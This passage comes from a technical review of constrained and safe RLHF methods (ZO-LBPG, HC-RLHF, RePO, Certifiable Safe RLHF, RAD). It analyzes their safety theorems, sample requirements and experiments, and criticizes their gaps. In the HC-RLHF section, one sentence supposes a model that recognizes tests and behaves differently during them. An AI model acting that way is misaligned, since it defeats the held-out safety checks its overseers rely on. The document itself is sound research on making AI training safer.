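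- Near the limit, some change in the parameters improves all the nearly violated constraints at once, at a rate of at least $\ell$. This could fail if one constraint limited dangerous advice and another limited needless refusals.
- The link functions are known. The confidence bounds allow for noise in the judgments but not for a wrong link, which can make an unsafe policy look safe however many people judge it.

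### The convergence theorem

Theorem 4.3 bounds how far the final policy's reward falls short of the best feasible reward. With the same probability, the shortfall is at most

$$(1-\kappa)^T\Delta_0+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac mc\Big)+\frac{3M_g\eta}{4\mu_F}+m\eta\Big(1+\log\frac{1}{c\eta(1-\gamma)}\Big).$$

The first term is what remains of the initial shortfall $\Delta_0$, which shrinks by a factor of $1-\kappa$ per step. The second comes from the limits of the policy class, and $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures how badly the class approximates the advantages of actions. The last two come from the barrier and from stopping when the estimated gradient is small, and a smaller $\eta$ reduces both.

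The second term is zero for tables of probabilities but can be very large for networks, because of the division by $c$. With three constraints, the factor $1+m/c$ is above 300,000.

The third term depends on $M_g$, which bounds how strongly the parameters affect log-probabilities, and $\mu_F$, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how much changes in the parameters affect the policy's choices. The theorem assumes that one positive $\mu_F$ works for all parameter values, but the softmax tables in the paper's simulation do not satisfy this. For a softmax policy with one state and two actions, the eigenvalue is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first action, and it goes to zero as the policy becomes certain. A weaker assumption that covers only the policies training visits might hold, but the best policy in a small constrained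 problem is usually deterministic in some states, so the eigenvalue shrinks as training approaches it. The safety theorem does not use the assumption about $\mu_F$.

### How many judgments the theory requires

To get within about $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs $\varepsilon^{-2}$ training steps. At each step it estimates the margins from $\varepsilon^{-4}$ conversations with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ judgments each, and the gradients from $d^3\varepsilon^{-3}$ pairs with $d^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ judgments each, where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. The total is

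$$\varepsilon^{-8}+d^5\varepsilon^{-7}.$$

Chen and colleagues correctly describe the leading term, $\varepsilon^{-8}$, as dimension-free, since it does not contain $d$, but it is the larger term only when $\varepsilon$ is below $d^{-5}$. For $d=8$, this means an error below 0.00003, which would take about $10^{36}$ judgments. At a more realistic error of 0.1, the second term is over 3,000 times as large as the first. Fine-tuning a million parameters would make $d^5$ equal to $10^{30}$.

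The omitted constants are also large. They include a factor of $c^{-8}$, which is at least 400 million for one constraint and about $10^{40}$ for three.

### The simulation: two thirds of primal-dual iterates were unsafe

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a version of ZPGPD-HF on a CMDP with 6 states, 3 actions and three safety constraints. Both methods started from a policy that chose actions at random, met all three constraints and had a reward of 3.87. The best feasible policy had a reward of 5.31, and the best policy without constraints had 5.88. Each run had 2,000 training steps, and simulated evaluators answered according to the Bradley-Terry model. The experiment had a low-noise version with 64 evaluators per question and a high-noise version with 8 evaluators per question and fewer conversations.

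| Method | Noise | Unsafe iterates | Worst margin of an iterate | Worst margin of any policy run | Final shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | +0.081 | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | +0.127 | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| ZPGPD-HF | Low | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| ZPGPD-HF | High | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

Across ten random seeds, ZO-LBPG kept every policy safe but achieved only about 60% of the possible improvement in reward with low noise and 35% with high noise. ZPGPD-HF achieved 94% and 87%, partly by violating the constraints. Its average margin over the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts.

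That average partly reflects how Chen and colleagues tuned the baseline. Of four settings, they chose the one whose average margin was closest to zero, and a policy that oscillates around the limit on three constraints will violate at least one of them much of the time. The other settings also gave between 33% and 83% unsafe iterates, so the choice does not explain the whole result. But developers who wanted safe iterates could give a primal-dual method stricter limits. The worst violation by any policy in the low-noise runs was 0.192, and the starting policy met every constraint by at least 0.26, so there was room to tighten each limit by 0.2. Chen and colleagues did not report a comparison with this stricter baseline, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires a barrier.

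Without coupling, ZO-LBPG remained safe, but its shortfall rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Doubling the number of pairs reduced the shortfall to 0.48. Adding coupling to ZPGPD-HF lowered its share of unsafe iterates only from 66.6% to 64.1%, because the oscillation of $\lambda$ causes most of the violations.

### A language model with eight trainable parameters

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Chen and colleagues froze the model's roughly 3 billion parameters and trained only eight numbers, two at each of four places in its middle layers. In each pair, one number shifts the model's internal activations along a direction that separates safe from unsafe responses, and the other shifts them along a direction that separates more helpful from less helpful responses. They computed these directions from labeled responses before training. When they chose directions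 without such data, changing the numbers had almost no effect on either score. The experiment therefore tests how well the algorithm adjusts eight numbers along directions chosen in advance from labeled data, which is far easier than ordinary fine-tuning.

The safety dials started at 0.5, which gave a margin of 0.89. Training lasted 300 steps, with three seeds for each constrained method and one for the unconstrained run.

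| Method | Iterates with a negative estimated margin | Lowest estimated margin | Helpfulness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |
| No constraint | 91.7% | −1.029 | 3.52 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 5. About 31% of the ZPGPD-HF iterates had margins more than two standard errors below zero, so noise does not explain most of the violations. ZO-LBPG's lowest estimated margin, +0.025, is within one standard error (0.05) of zero. But its margin settled at around 0.17, and we would expect several hundred noisy estimates around that level to include one this low by chance.

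The evidence for the changed policies is weaker. Each of the 512 changed policies at a given step produced only one response, so the researchers could estimate the group's average margin but not any single policy's margin. The average was significantly negative at 26.6% of steps for ZPGPD-HF and at no steps for ZO-LBPG. Chen and colleagues state that none of ZO-LBPG's changed policies was unsafe, but these measurements cannot establish that.

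The primal-dual method did better if only the final model matters. Its safe iterates late in training had an average helpfulness of 2.86, so a developer who could identify one of them would have a more helpful model than ZO-LBPG produced.

The experiment used simulated evaluators instead of people. The Beaver reward and cost models supplied the true scores, and a computer drew the evaluators' judgments from them. At each step, each of the 256 evaluators judged 1,024 responses for safety and compared 512 pairs on both helpfulness and harmlessness. That makes 524,288 judgments per step and about 157 million per run. At ten seconds per judgment, one run would take a person more than 200 working years. The simulated evaluators followed the assumed link function exactly, so the experiment does not show what happens when real people depart from it.

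The constraint also allowed a lot of harm. Chen and colleagues converted the Beaver costs to safety scores between 0 and 5 and required an average score of at least 2.25. If safe responses have a Beaver cost of −6 and harmful ones +6, a policy meets this requirement even when 47% of its responses are harmful.

### Settings outside the theorem

The settings in both experiments are far from meeting the conditions of Theorem 4.2. The limits in the table use the most favorable value of $\ell$ and set $L_V=0.5$, the researchers' upper bound on the slopes.

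| Quantity | Simulation: theorem requires | Simulation: used | Language model: theorem requires | Language model: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T\delta$, bound on the chance of failure | Below 1 | 100 | Below 1 | 30 |
| $\mu$, size of the change to the parameters | At most $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.05 to 0.5 | At most 0.004 | Up to 0.5 |
| $w_c$, allowance for error in a margin | At most $7\times10^{-15}$ | At least 0.01 | At most $2\times10^{-6}$ | About 0.15 |

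The first problem is easy to fix. The theorem guarantees safety with probability at least $1-T\delta$, but this bound is meaningless here because it equals −99 for the simulation and −29 for the language model. Reducing $\delta$ enough to raise the bound to 95% would widen the confidence intervals by only 50% to 60%.

The other two would take far more data or much smaller changes to the policy. In the simulation, cutting conversations off after 40 steps already causes an error of up to 0.01 in each margin, which is over a trillion times the allowed width. The convergence theorem is also far from practical use. With the same figures, cutting the first term of its bound to about a third would take more than $10^{15}$ training steps, compared with the 2,000 in the experiment.

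Chen and colleagues also replaced the theorem's formula for $w_c$ with a multiple of the standard error measured in each batch. For the language model, the formula would have given an allowance of about 25, but no margin could exceed 2.75, so every lower confidence bound would have been negative and the algorithm could not have taken a first step. They set the curvature bound $M_V$ at five times the largest curvature they had measured. This is sensible, but measurements at some policies don't prove a bound for all of them. The policies in these experiments therefore stayed safe under a cautious step-size rule, with simulated judges and at most 18 trainable parameters, but the theorem didn't guarantee that they would.

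## HC-RLHF: a statistical safety test on held-out prompts

The guarantees described so far depend on how training proceeds, and most need conditions that no language model meets. High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), introduced by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, instead gets its guarantee from testing the trained model. The algorithm sets some prompts aside before training and returns the trained model only if its responses to those prompts show, with high confidence, that its expected cost is within the limit. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

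### Seldonian algorithms

The approach comes from Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behavior $g$, which is above zero when the behavior is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ that learns from data $D$ is Seldonian if

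$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the random choice of data. If many developers each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, we would expect at most a fraction $\delta$ of them to get an unacceptable result. The algorithm's designer has to prove this once, so that users don't need to find the right penalty for each application.

The algorithm must be able to return no solution, because a user may ask for something impossible or for more confidence than the data can support. The guarantee allows some chance of failure because, as UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page explains, an algorithm that required certainty could never return a solution.

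The idea grew out of earlier algorithms for digital marketing. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), those algorithms guaranteed with probability $1-\delta$ that a new policy would perform at or above a level the user had chosen. Thomas and colleagues extended this guarantee to other kinds of behavior. In one test, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized this. Their Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials.

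### Training under a pessimistic constraint

HC-RLHF divides its prompts into a training set and a test set. On the training set it maximizes reward with the usual KL penalty, but under a stricter limit on cost:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[c]+K\,\hat{S}[c]\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,n-1}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb E}$ and $\hat S$ are the average and standard deviation of the sampled costs, $B$ is the batch size, $n$ is the number of test prompts, and $t_{1-\delta,k}$ is a quantile of Student's $t$ distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra allowance is there because training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same prompts, so the final version tends to look safer on those prompts than it is.

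This allowance is much larger than the one in the final test. With $\delta=0.1$, 4,000 test prompts and a batch of 128 responses, $K$ is about 0.50. If costs have a standard deviation of five points, training aims for an average cost 2.5 points below the limit, while the final test requires a margin of 0.1 points.

The term in $\hat S$ also has a side effect. Write $\mu$ and $s$ for the current average and standard deviation of cost. Apart from a constant, the training signal for each response subtracts $\lambda$ times

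$$c+\frac{K}{2s}(c-\mu)^2.$$

This penalty is smallest when $c=\mu-s/K$. With $K=0.5$, a response more than two standard deviations below the average cost gets a larger penalty as it becomes safer. This can make training less effective, but it doesn't affect the test's validity.

### Why the theorem needs no convergence result

After training, the candidate answers the $n$ test prompts and the cost model scores the responses. Let $\bar c$ be the average score and $s$ now the standard deviation of these scores. The test calculates an upper confidence bound on the expected cost:

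$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The algorithm returns the candidate if $U\le\tau$. The theorem states that it returns an unsafe model, one with an expected cost above $\tau$, with probability at most $\delta$. This holds because an unsafe model passes only if $U\le\tau<\mathbb E[c]$, which means the bound $U$ is below the true expected cost. A valid bound falls below the true expected cost with probability at most $\delta$.

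The argument works for any candidate trained without the test prompts. Training may have oscillated, stopped early or used a poor value of $\lambda$, and the network may be unable to represent the best policy. These problems make a candidate less helpful or more likely to fail the test, but they do not raise the probability that an unsafe candidate passes. A developer could apply the same test to a Safe RLHF or DPO model and get the same guarantee.

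The published algorithm mistakenly compares the bound with zero instead of $\tau$, so it matches the theorem only when $\tau=0$. With a limit of $\tau=-12$, it would accept a model whose expected cost was −1. Subtracting $\tau$ from every score fixes this.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a released model is safe with probability $1-\delta$. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, and 95 of them have an expected cost just above the limit. With $\delta=0.05$, about five of the 95 will pass by luck. If the other five models are safe and all pass, about half of the released models are unsafe, even though the theorem holds.

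### The t-test and Hoeffding's inequality

The bound above comes from Student's t-test, which is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, it is an approximation that improves as $n$ grows. HC-RLHF with a t-test is therefore quasi-Seldonian, the term Thomas and colleagues use for an algorithm that relies on such an approximation.

The approximation can be poor when severe harm is rare. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 have a cost of −0.01 and the other has a cost of +20. The expected cost is about +0.01, so the model is unsafe at a limit of zero. But a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no severe one. All the scores are then equal, the standard deviation is zero, and the model passes. The unsafe model therefore has a 37% chance of passing, although the test is meant to limit that chance to 5%.

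Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem. If every cost lies between $a$ and $b$, the bound is

$$U=\bar c+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and it holds for any distribution within that range. The disadvantage is that the width of the range replaces the standard deviation, which is usually much smaller. A neural network's scores also have no natural limits, so developers would have to cap them, and a cap at the top understates the worst harm.

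The table shows both bounds for a model with an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, with $\delta=0.05$ and a limit of zero. The Hoeffding bound assumes costs between −20 and 20. The last column gives the chance of passing the t-test if −0.2 is the true expected cost.

| Test prompts | t-test bound | Result of t-test | Hoeffding bound | Chance of passing t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
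| 200 | +0.03 | No Solution Found | +3.26 | 41% |
| 1,000 | −0.10 | Released | +1.35 | 94% |
| 4,000 | −0.15 | Released | +0.57 | Over 99% |

With 200 prompts, this safe model would fail the test more often than it passed. The theorem limits how often unsafe models pass, but keeping safe models from failing requires more data. Releasing a model with this sample average takes about 270 prompts with the t-test and about 60,000 with Hoeffding's inequality.

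### No failures in n trials

Developers can also count harmful responses instead of averaging scores. If a model gives harmful responses at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$. This is where the earlier figure of one in a thousand for 3,000 harmless responses comes from. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One harmful response raises it from 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

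This rule makes no assumption about the distribution of costs, and it works with human judgments. But it treats all harmful responses as equally bad, and it needs a large sample to show that they are rare. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 responses with no harmful ones among them.

### Experiments with three small models

The researchers tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMa3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each model on the Alpaca instruction data, then trained reward and cost models on the BeaverTails comparisons. They compared HC-RLHF with the fine-tuned starting model and with Safe RLHF, which used the same reward and cost models.

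The researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B to measure how often it returned an unsafe model. Each run used 1,000 resampled data points, with $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.1$. All 30 candidates passed the algorithm's safety test, and none was unsafe when checked on a large separate dataset.

By the rule above, no failures in 30 independent runs would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the promised 10%, but these runs resampled the same data and so were not fully independent. Every candidate was also safe, so the test never had to reject one. The result therefore shows that the pessimistic training worked at this limit, but not how well the test catches unsafe models. A more informative experiment would run the test on candidates just above the limit and count how many passed.

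A second experiment varied the limit for LLaMa3.2-3B, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF failed to do so at −9 and −12. The researchers ran each method only once per limit, which they acknowledge is too few runs to estimate a failure rate. They argue that users of Safe RLHF cannot know in advance whether a given limit will work. However, HC-RLHF in effect trains with a lower limit, and Safe RLHF might also have met −9 if trained with a limit of −11.5.

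A GPT-4-family model also compared the responses. It was GPT-4 according to the paper's main text, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini according to the appendix. The comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness each used 100 prompts, and the overall comparison used prompts from eight categories of harm.

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
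| LLaMa3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| LLaMa3.2-3B | Overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The researchers report a similar pattern for Qwen2-1.5B. Against the starting models, HC-RLHF won 80% to 87% of comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B and 72% to 87% on LLaMa3.2-3B. Its leads over Safe RLHF in helpfulness are too large to be chance, but its leads in harmlessness could be chance, with sign-test p-values of about 0.06 and 0.10. Surprisingly, a stricter safety constraint produced more helpful models. This may be because HC-RLHF used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than the PPO used in Safe RLHF.

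The trained cost models classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe. This figure depends on the models' boundary between safe and harmful.

### A safe average with many harmful responses

Like Safe RLHF, the test limits only the expected cost. In the worked example, the model passes with 1,000 prompts, but if its costs follow a normal distribution, 46% of its responses would have a cost above zero.

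In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) criticize limits on expected cost, including HC-RLHF's, for this reason. They compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Ideally, the new model would have a lower cost at every quantile, so that its median response would be less harmful than the reference model's, its worst 1% less harmful than the reference model's worst 1%, and so on. Their method adds up the improvements across quantiles and requires the total to reach a minimum. Developers can give the worst responses more weight.

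This constraint is weaker than the ideal because it ignores quantiles that get worse. With equal weights and a required total of 10, a model can meet it by lowering the cost of 90% of its responses by 12 points, however harmful the other 10% become. The researchers acknowledge that the constraint guarantees a reduction in risk only if the ignored increases in cost are small enough, and say that these increases typically approach zero by the end of training.

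In their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the version that considers only the worst tenth of responses produced 97% safe responses according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for the version with equal weights. They did not compare these models with HC-RLHF or apply a held-out test to them.

### What zero means without safety labels

HC-RLHF trains its cost model without safety labels, so the data don't determine what level of harm a cost of zero represents. The theorem requires a cost limit, but the researchers give no evidence that zero separates safe responses from harmful ones.

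In their 2026 experiments, Chittepu and colleagues again trained a cost model on BeaverTails comparisons alone. A cost of zero was about the average for the reference model's responses, 55% of which scored as safe. This is probably because of the loss function. Each comparison pushes one score up and the other down equally, so the loss doesn't shift the overall level of the scores from where it started.

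If the cost models in the HC-RLHF experiments behaved the same way, the starting model was already close to a limit of zero, and fine-tuning had to do little more than avoid making the model more harmful on average. That would make the 30 successful runs less impressive. Stricter limits such as −12 require a real improvement, but nobody can tell from the number alone how harmful a model with that average would be.

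Developers could avoid the problem by setting the limit relative to the reference model, as Huang and colleagues do. Both models would answer the same test prompts, and developers would apply the t-test to the differences in cost.

### The same judge in training and testing

The test prompts are new to the candidate, but the responses are scored by the same cost model that guided its training. If the candidate has learned to write harmful responses whose harm this model underestimates, it will probably write them on the test prompts too. Using more prompts makes the estimate of the learned cost more precise but doesn't correct this error. Human judgments of the test responses would provide an independent check, and the guarantee would then apply to harm as judged by those people.

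Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, aim for a guarantee that does not depend on a learned score being right. Their algorithm, POSTPI, uses a dataset of preferences and has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a policy that is worse than a chosen initial policy under the true reward, which nobody observes. They tested it in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, not on language models.

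The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose 2% of test prompts are attacks, with an average cost of +6, and the rest have an average cost of −0.33, so the overall average is −0.2. If attacks rise to 6% of prompts after release, the average becomes +0.05 and the model is over the limit, although its behavior hasn't changed. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection, but leaves such shifts to future work. A model that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them would also undermine the guarantee.

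### Testing again after a failure

When the algorithm finds no solution, the developer decides what to do next and might return to the base model. In the theorem, "No Solution Found" is safe by definition. That is reasonable if nothing is released, but the base model has not passed the test either and may be more harmful than the rejected candidate.

A developer may instead train another candidate and test again. HC-RLHF's pessimistic constraint accounts for repeated comparisons during training, but the researchers give no rule for repeated safety tests. If every candidate is just over the limit and each test uses new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is $1-(1-\delta)^k$ after $k$ attempts. With $\delta=0.05$, this chance is 40% after ten attempts and 64% after twenty.

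The standard correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of attempts planned. For ten attempts, each test uses 0.005. In the worked example with 1,000 prompts, this raises the bound from −0.10 to −0.04, so the model still passes. The increase is small because the required margin grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks.

Developers can reuse the same test prompts under this rule if they learn only that the candidate failed. They could then have planned the whole series of candidates in advance, so the probabilities of error add up to at most $\delta$. But if they read the harmful responses and train the next model to avoid them, the test prompts have become training data, and they need new prompts for the next test.

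If the number of attempts isn't fixed in advance, developers can assign $\delta/2$ to the first test, $\delta/4$ to the second, and so on. The total never exceeds $\delta$, but later tests need more data. For a model like the one in the example, the first test would need about 390 prompts and the tenth about 1,500.

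## Rectified penalties: from average cost to individual responses

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. In the three-answer example, the best policy under a limit of zero gave the harmful answer half the time. Lowering the limit to −0.8 cuts that share to 10% and raises $\lambda$ from 0.73 to about 1.83. But the lower limit works only because no answer in the example has a cost below −1. If the refusal had a cost of −10, the same limit would allow 70% harmful answers, because refusing 13% of the time would bring the average down far enough.

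Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero. Limiting the average cost on each prompt separately would prevent this trade between prompts, but it would not help in the three-answer example, which has only one prompt. Limiting the cost of every response prevents both problems. Dai and colleagues first stated this requirement and then relaxed it.

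### RePO: no credit for extra safety

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part. For a given penalty weight $\lambda$, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\max\{c(x,y),0\}\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A response with a cost of 5 still loses $5\lambda$, but responses with costs of −1 and −10 now both lose nothing. An ordinary penalty favors the response with a cost of −10, which may be a blunt refusal, over a safe and useful answer with a cost of −1.

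The theorem concerns the problem in which every response must have a cost of at most zero. Peng and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to

$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;-\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{c,0\}\big].$$

If the policy never gives a harmful response, the last term is zero. If it ever does, the average of the positive parts is above zero, and the expression grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases. The theorem needs neither strict feasibility nor convexity, but it does not show that training converges, and it requires a $\lambda$ that can grow without limit. Any ordinary language model gives harmful text some probability, so its inner maximum is always infinite.

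In the experiments, $\lambda$ could rise but never fall, and Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 for one model and 80 for the other, so the penalty was finite. In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$, a penalty of 5 reduces the harmful answer's weight from 6.03 to 0.041, while the two safe weights still add up to 1.39. About 2.8% of answers are therefore harmful. A larger penalty lowers this share, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, as a later section explains.

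RePO's training algorithm also departs from the objective. It splits each batch into safe and harmful responses and applies the cost term only to the harmful ones, comparing each one's cost with a learned estimate of the average. If the estimated average for a prompt is 8, the cost term makes a harmful response with a cost of 3 more likely. An exact gradient would do even more to make safe responses more likely.

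Peng and colleagues trained two models with the first-round Beaver reward and cost models. The same cost model scored responses to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and GPT-4o judged responses to a different set of prompts, mostly from four other safety datasets.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, Beaver cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No safety training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
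| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

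RePO produced the largest share of safe responses for both models, according to both judges. RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than rectification, although Peng and colleagues argue that comparing them isolates its effect. For Alpaca-7B, the baseline was the published Beaver-v1 model. For Llama-3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF, and its reward term had a scale of only 0.05.

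Peng and colleagues tested safety compensation more directly in another experiment. They selected training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. Safe RLHF therefore gave the model little incentive to reduce harm further, and about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still harmful at the end of training, compared with only a few with RePO. The researchers did not test Safe RLHF with a stricter limit, which might have narrowed the gap.

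### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectified penalty, but takes the positive part after averaging. With a limit $d$ and a fixed $\lambda$, its objective before the KL penalty is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\max\{\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0\}.$$

The paper acknowledges that this enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". The difference is large in the three-answer example. Here $\lambda=5$, $\beta=1$ and the limit is zero:

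| Penalty | Harmful answers under the best policy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]$ | 0.02% |
| RePO: $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max\{c,0\}]$ | 2.8% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF: $\lambda\max\{\mathbb{E}[c],0\}$ | 50% |

A finite penalty is therefore enough to enforce the average limit, but it doesn't prevent individual harmful responses. When strong duality holds, any $\lambda$ at or above the optimal multiplier gives the same policy as the constrained problem, so developers don't need to find a precise weight. In the example, every rectified penalty above 0.73 leaves exactly half the answers harmful, whereas an ordinary penalty of 5 pushes the average cost almost to −1, far below the limit.

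The paper's theorem gives a weaker guarantee without assuming strong duality. If every reward is at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, then the policy that maximizes the penalized objective earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy, and its expected cost is at most $d+\varepsilon$.

If rewards can be negative, $\lambda$ needs to be twice as large. Suppose the cost limit is zero and there are two possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.15, the other with a reward of −1 and a cost of zero. With $\lambda=10$, the theorem would bound the average cost at 0.1. But the first response scores $1-1.5=-0.5$, which is higher than the second's −1, so the best policy always gives the first and has an average cost of 0.15. Including the KL penalty could require a still larger $\lambda$.

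The certificate thus covers the average learned cost of a policy that solves the penalized problem exactly. It does not cover individual responses, and it does not test the trained model as HC-RLHF does. The experiments used a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by trial, without reference to $R_{\max}$. If rewards reach 20, a $\lambda$ of 20 guarantees only that the average cost is at most 1 above the limit, which is true of any policy because the paper's costs lie between 0 and 1.

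That narrow range helps limit safety compensation. The cost is a classifier's estimated probability of harm, so it can't fall below zero, and a safe response can offset a harmful one only slightly. If the average cost is at most 0.05, no more than a tenth of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or more.

### A cost model meant to read meaning

The researchers built this classifier by fine-tuning the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 labeled responses, including safe ones that contain alarming words. They argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords. For example, it marked a response as unsafe even though the response advised calling a locksmith instead of picking a lock.

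They then used both cost models to classify Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. The new cost model classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of these. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe, and experts agreed on 86. Sensitivity to keywords may not explain the whole gap. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the Beaver cost model rated over 90% of Beaver-v1's responses safe, although on different prompts. A difference in the two groups' thresholds could also be responsible.

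Human judges compared the resulting models on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that its model won 59.5% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness. Against SACPO, the model won only 51.9% on harmlessness. The model differed from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, so these results do not show which change helped. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, it gave 106 safe responses, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. But the new classifier judged these responses, and it had also guided training.

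### RAD: a limit on the distribution of costs

The quantile method that Chittepu and colleagues published in 2026 is called risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD). The ideal behind it, a cost no higher than the reference model's at any quantile, is known as first-order stochastic dominance. If $Q_\pi(q)$ is the trained model's cost at quantile $q$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ the reference model's, the constraint that RAD enforces is

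$$G=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),0\}\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

Let $B$ be the same weighted total for the quantiles that got worse, and let $\rho_w(\pi)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_\pi(q)\,dq$, a weighted average of costs known as a spectral risk measure. Since the change in $\rho_w$ is $B-G$, it follows that

$$\rho_w(\pi)\le\rho_w(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\kappa+B.$$

$\rho_w$ is the ordinary average cost when the weights are equal, and the average cost of the worst tenth when all the weight is on that tenth. The guaranteed reduction is the full $\kappa$ only if $B$ is zero. In the three-answer example, $\kappa=0.4$ limits harmful answers to 10% with equal weights and to 8% with weight only on the worst tenth. RAD pools the costs from all prompts, so a model can still become more harmful on one kind of prompt if it improves enough on others.

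In the main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues gave the two methods comparable targets, with $\kappa=10$ for RAD and a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. The version of RAD that considers only the worst tenth of responses had the largest share of safe responses, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost. In another version, the weights rise exponentially toward the worst responses. It was about as helpful as Safe RLHF, and 96% of its responses were safe according to the cost model.

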